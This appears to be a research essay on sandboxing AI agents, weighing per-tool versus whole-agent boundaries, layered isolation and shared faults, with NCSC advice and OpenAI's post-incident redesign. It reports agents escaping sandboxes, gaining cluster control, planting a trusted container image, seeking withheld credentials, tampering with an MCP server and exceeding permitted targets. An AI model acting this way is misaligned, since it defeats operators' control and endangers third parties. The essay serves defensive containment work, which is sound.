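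According to OpenAI, in an assessment led by security experts, GPT-6 Astra found previously unknown flaws in a hardened browser and operating system, escaped the browser's sandbox and ran commands on the host, at least under some conditions. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* describes a different browser test, in which the model also took control of a browser process. The testers had switched off the browser's content sandbox, so a complete attack on an ordinary browser would have required a further escape, and the test doesn't show whether the sandbox would have held.

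These tests don't measure how often a model would try to escape without being told to. OpenAI built a test based on the Hugging Face incident, in which models face a difficult or impossible task and could make progress by going beyond the target they have permission to attack. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its usual safeguards, did so 48% of the time, and Astra never did. Astra is more capable of breaking a boundary than its predecessor but, in this test, was less inclined to cross one. That is encouraging for everyday use, but a sandbox meant to contain a misaligned model has to work even if the model is more inclined to escape than it appeared in testing.

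### The missing comparison

These tests vary the model, the weakness or the kind of sandbox. No published test appears to vary how much is inside the sandbox while keeping the kind of sandbox the same.

SandboxEscapeBench couldn't easily make this comparison because its agent has only one tool that does anything, the shell. Sandboxing each plug-in would therefore mean sandboxing the shell and leaving the harness outside. The benchmark has no mailbox, private folder or second plug-in whose safety could depend on where the boundary goes.

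Research on sandboxes has the same gap. Andronchik and Lokhmakov compare the strength of the software that enforces five sandboxes. Rashidi describes a design that can undo an agent's actions, and reports that the design intercepted every high-risk command in its own evaluation. But according to Andronchik and Lokhmakov, its developers tested it with only one agent and didn't compare it with Docker, gVisor or Firecracker. The tests of IsolateGPT compared separated apps with apps in one shared environment, but the attackers were malicious apps and the shared version had no boundary between apps.

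*Airlock* (Abdollahi, Al Sadi and colleagues, November 2026) comes closest in its set-up. It describes a system that runs the agent and its supervisor in separate confidential virtual machines (VMs), whose memory the processor keeps private even from the host. The supervisor enforces the agent's permissions, holds its credentials and keeps the log. *Airlock* contrasts this with a design in which both share one confidential VM, so an agent that takes over the machine can also take over the supervisor.

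The two designs use the same kind of boundary but enclose different things, so comparing them is a suitable way to test granularity. But the experiments measured whether the system worked and how fast it ran, and no model tried to break out of either design. Connections between the two machines carried 51–70% less data per second than connections within one, while reading and writing files slowed by less than 15%. The security advantage rests on the researchers' reasoning and on the assumption that the hardware and the supervisor's own software have no exploitable flaws.

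*Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* argues for sandboxing the whole agent, as NemoClaw does, rather than each skill. A sandbox around one skill gives incomplete protection if the skill can reach a helper tool that has no sandbox, and sandboxing the whole agent avoids most such gaps. But the paper's attacks on the separation between tools inside NemoClaw's sandbox all succeeded, so the sandbox blocked some routes to the host but left routes between tools open.

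### What the existing tests suggest about granularity

Granularity can change *f*, the probability that a sandbox has a flaw. In each of the three level 1 tasks, the container has access it should never have had: control of the host's Docker daemon, full privileges on the host, or permission to change one of the host's system folders. Developers sometimes grant such access for convenience, for example to let a coding agent build its own containers. Because a sandbox around the whole agent needs every tool's permissions, one tool that needs dangerous access can make the whole sandbox easy to escape. If each plug-in has its own sandbox, developers can limit that access to a tool that doesn't let the model run its own programs.

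Finer sandboxes also create more configurations to get wrong. Suppose that each configuration has a 1% chance of a serious flaw and that a model escapes through such a flaw 84% of the time. If a designer configures *k* sandboxes separately and the mistakes are independent, the chance that the model can escape from at least one is

1 − (1 − 0.01 × 0.84)ᵏ.

This is 0.8% for one sandbox, 3.3% for four and 29% for forty. The calculation assumes that the model can run its own code in every sandbox. In the office agent it can do so only in the shell, so the true figure for four sandboxes would be closer to 0.8%. Using a fresh sandbox for each call doesn't multiply the risk this way either, because the harness normally builds every shell sandbox from the same configuration, so either all of them have the flaw or none do.

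Destroying a sandbox after each call probably does less against a model than against a malicious plug-in. A plug-in's code disappears with the sandbox, but the model's context is in the harness, so the model can use what it learned from one failed attempt in the next. In the Trail of Bits test, the agent ran outside the virtual machine and kept a log of its findings over roughly 12 hours. A fresh sandbox would have removed files and running programs left by earlier attempts, which could slow an attack, but the log would have survived. Trail of Bits recommends both a clean environment for each use and a limit on how long the agent can work. The time limit gives the agent less time to build on earlier findings, which a clean environment doesn't erase.

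Some evidence for finer boundaries comes from Anthropic's use of early versions of Mythos Preview, where nobody had told the model to escape. According to Anthropic, the model several times examined other running programs to obtain credentials that the company had chosen not to give it. In one case it altered a running MCP server to try to change where the server sent data. In another it got a tool meant only for editing files to run code. A separate sandbox for the MCP server should have prevented the alteration. These are individual cases with no matching runs in which the tools were separate, so they show a route that finer boundaries would close but not how much safer an agent would be overall.

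A direct test would be fairly easy to design. Researchers could give the same model the office agent's four tools and 22 calls in four setups, one for each placement of the boundary, all using identical microVMs. They could then repeat the trials with a malicious search plug-in, with hidden instructions in a supplier's page, and with a model told to steal a contract. In each trial they would record which resources the attacker reached, whether it got to the host, and whether it crashed anything. They would also need to count how often the agent finished its ordinary work, because a design that stops the agent from reading the contracts would look secure in a test that measured only theft.

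## Whether several boundaries together do better than one

A common proposal is to put a strong sandbox round the whole agent and narrower ones inside it, which security engineers call defence in depth. The security engineer akingscote (2026) prefers this nesting for agents in *Sandboxing and AI*, with gVisor containers inside a Kubernetes cluster that has its own network rules and monitoring.

The number of boundaries an attacker has to cross depends on the attack. Suppose each of the office agent's four tools runs in its own process sandbox, and all four sandboxes run inside one microVM. To reach the user's other files, a malicious search plug-in has to escape its sandbox and then the microVM. It only has to escape its sandbox to reach the contracts, because they are in the microVM too. If text on a supplier's page causes the model to e-mail a contract to a stranger, neither boundary prevents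 it, because the agent is permitted to read the contract and send the e-mail.

Where both layers apply, they work best when they are different kinds. NVIDIA recommends adding virtualisation to the operating-system rules that cover every process in the sandbox. MITRE, an American research nonprofit, likewise tells device designers that they can use containers and virtual machines together.

### What the NCSC recommends

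The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the government body that advises on computer security, published interim advice on agents in August 2026. Turner reports in *NCSC Publishes Interim Guidance on Agentic AI Security* that the NCSC warns agents may find mistakes or flaws in the controls around them, so it encourages organisations to use several layers of isolation and check the configuration regularly. The technology consultant Heaton (2026) takes this to mean that one layer of sandboxing isn't enough for high-stakes work, in *NCSC has written the rules for AI that acts on its own*.

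The NCSC grades the isolation of the machine and the isolation of the network separately. The machine scale has four levels, from an agent that runs alongside other work with no isolation to one on dedicated hardware. Heaton lists the four network levels:

1. The agent has unrestricted internet access.
2. It can reach only an approved list of addresses.
3. It can reach only the service that runs the model.
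4. It has no outside connection, and the model runs inside the sandbox.

Keeping the two scales separate is sensible, because an agent on its own hardware with an open internet connection would be at the top of one and the bottom of the other. Turner reports that the NCSC prefers a disconnected environment for the riskiest work, with the tools and information downloaded in advance. That setup would have ruled out a live package service like the one OpenAI's agents used to reach the internet.

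The NCSC also advises running the agent separately from the supporting infrastructure and from the service that runs the model, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems*. Each agent should have its own identity and only the credentials its task needs.

This advice treats the agent as a whole. Adding narrower boundaries inside the agent can improve on it, because different tools can then have different network access. The office agent as a whole needs level 2, since it has to reach a search service and a mailbox. Its shell and file reader don't need the network, and separate sandboxes would let the designer block their access.

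### Why independence matters more than the number of layers

The case for several layers rests on a simple calculation. If a sandbox fails in 10% of an agent's attempts to get out, and a second layer also fails in 10%, both fail together in only 1% of attempts. But this is true only if the failures are independent. Suppose there is also some fault that defeats every layer at once, in 5% of attempts. With *n* layers that each otherwise fail with probability *p*, and a shared fault with probability *c*, the chance of an escape is

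*P* = *c* + (1 − *c*) × *p*ⁿ.

For two layers, this gives 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.01, or about 6%. The table shows the results for more layers, with *p* still at 10%.

| Layers | No shared fault | Shared fault in 1% of attempts | Shared fault in 5% of attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10.9% | 14.5% |
| 2 | 1% | 2.0% | 6.0% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 1.1% | 5.1% |
| 4 | 0.01% | 1.0% | 5.0% |

If a shared fault has a 5% chance of defeating every layer, adding a third layer lowers the risk by less than one percentage point, and no number of layers can bring it below 5%. Reducing that chance to 1% lowers the risk far more, even with only two layers. These rates are invented, but the pattern holds whenever the shared fault is more likely than all the layers failing separately.

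OpenAI argues that a group of agents would have to get past several independent controls simultaneously, but this is true only if someone restores any broken layer before the next attempt. Suppose an agent makes ten attempts on two independent layers, each of which fails 10% of the time. If the operator restores both layers after every attempt, the agent has to beat both in the same attempt, and its chance of doing so at least once in ten attempts is 1 − 0.99¹⁰, or about 10%.

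If the inner layer stays open once the agent has got through it, the agent has about a 30% chance of getting through both layers. (It has a 35% chance of never getting through the inner layer, and a 35% chance of getting through the inner layer but not the outer one.) This is a reason to put short-lived sandboxes inside a lasting boundary. But the calculation assumes that the agent learns nothing from its failures, which may not hold, since OpenAI's agents left one another notes.

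### One kernel, one credential, one service

OpenAI's test environment had several layers before July 2026, and the Hugging Face incident provides the best public examples of what such layers can have in common.

Containers on a machine share one kernel, so a kernel flaw like the one agents used on 19 July can defeat all of them at once. Such a flaw can also defeat all four process sandboxes in the nested office agent, but not the microVM around them.

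The runs had separate containers but shared a credential for the package service, so one run put the others at risk by misusing that credential.

The package service offered a way around the container, the virtual machine and the network block together. It also supplied container images, from which new containers start. According to OpenAI, an agent working from 9 July got the service to store an image of the agent's choosing under a trusted name, because it wanted the target in its own test to run that image. The agent would have controlled any container built from the image from the start, however strong the sandbox. OpenAI found no evidence that any container ran the image.

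Boundaries can also fail together because of the people and programs that administer them. After agents gained administrator control of a cluster on 19 July, they set up public entry points that potentially exposed some of OpenAI's internal systems to the internet. A network boundary adds little protection against an intruder who can change its settings from inside.

Layers can also share an assumption. Anthropic observes that more capable models are better at reaching a goal by "routing around restrictions nobody thought to write down". If one team writes the rules for two layers, it may well leave the same restriction out of both.

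### OpenAI's environment after July

OpenAI began with emergency measures. On 20 July, it required a microVM for every workload in the affected environment and at first refused all outgoing connections. It also blocked access to the package service, which it later removed. For the longer-term design, OpenAI assumed that an attacker may take over any single run, service or machine. The table lists the design's main measures and what each one encloses.

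| Measure | What the boundary encloses | What it guards against |
|---|---|---|
| Sandboxes based on virtual machines for high-risk or untrusted code | The code of one run | Escape through a kernel shared with the host |
| Network controls on the sandbox | One run | Code connecting to systems it doesn't need |
| Separate network controls on the cluster | All the runs in a cluster | A run that has got past its own network controls |
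| Supporting services isolated, restricted or replaced | Each service that several runs use | A route round the other boundaries |
| Limits on who can change network boundaries | The cluster and its services | A compromised service opening a new way out |

OpenAI strengthened the boundary around each run and added others further out, but none of these measures separates one tool from another or one call from the next. This approach fits what went wrong, since the agents' main route led through a shared service. It isn't evidence against using inner boundaries for other work. The office agent has contracts and a mailbox to protect from its own tools, while an agent in a hacking test has little private data.

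The two layers of network control are the clearest attempt at independence. If an agent breaks out of its sandbox and disables the controls there, the cluster's controls should still stop its traffic. How independent the layers are depends partly on whether one administrator's credential can change both.

High-risk runs may also still use a shared service that supplies saved web pages for particular workflows, and OpenAI may allow other runs to fetch live pages case by case. In May, agents used an earlier version of such a service to write to outside accounts and set up a relay on another company's site. OpenAI now bars high-risk runs from any direct or indirect internet access, which would prevent a repeat if the controls work. Several changes were still under way when OpenAI described them in August.

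Adding another sandbox doesn't prevent harm an agent can do with access it already has. In an AISI hacking test, agents that had deliberately been given internet access took action against real people. *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes how AISI responded, with the NCSC's support, by tightening limits on internet access, monitoring tests while they run, and reviewing how it designs them. AISI had paused its riskiest tests, and it resumed most testing around the end of September.

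Monitoring is a useful extra layer because it usually fails for different reasons than a sandbox does. OpenAI says, in hindsight, that the system it now uses to monitor models' reasoning would have alerted its security team more than a day before agents broke into Hugging Face. Under the new rules, on-call teams are expected to pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that an alert is false. But akingscote expects the hard part of nested designs to be processing millions of early warning signs fast enough to act on them.

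### More settings to get wrong

The main objection to nesting is that every layer needs configuring, and a mistake in one can undo another. In Marchand and colleagues' escape benchmark, the outer virtual machine's login settings gave models an unplanned way out of the container. The researchers also recall an earlier test in which OpenAI's o1 model read protected files because the Docker interface on the host was misconfigured. Developers also sometimes weaken the outer sandbox to make the inner one run, as in shayon.dev's example of nested containers.

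An extra layer can make a good sandbox worse. Suppose a strong outer boundary fails in 1% of attempts and an independent inner one fails in 10%. Together they would fail in 0.1%. But if adding the inner layer brings a 2% chance of a setup mistake that opens a way round both, the total risk is about 2.1%, roughly twice that of the outer boundary alone. The stronger the outer boundary is, the smaller the chance of such a mistake must be for the inner layer to help.

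Operators can look for such mistakes before an agent finds them. If testing caught four out of five, the 2% would fall to 0.4% and the total to about 0.5%, half the risk of the outer boundary alone. Marchand and colleagues caught their own mistakes by checking the records of successful escapes to see whether each model had used the intended weakness.

One round of testing isn't enough, because the systems keep changing. OpenAI points out that several individually harmless changes can combine into a security gap over days or weeks. It is developing tools that use its own models to regularly attack its research environments, including the sandboxes, the supporting services and their configuration. *Securing AI testing environments*, published in November 2026 by Australia's national cyber security centre (ASD's ACSC), adds that organisations should also test their emergency shutdown.

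A sandbox that withstands one model's attacks in these tests may not withstand a stronger or more persistent model. The tests may also introduce another shared fault, because a misaligned model has a reason not to report a flaw in a sandbox that will later hold it. Having people or another developer's model run some of the tests would make them more independent.
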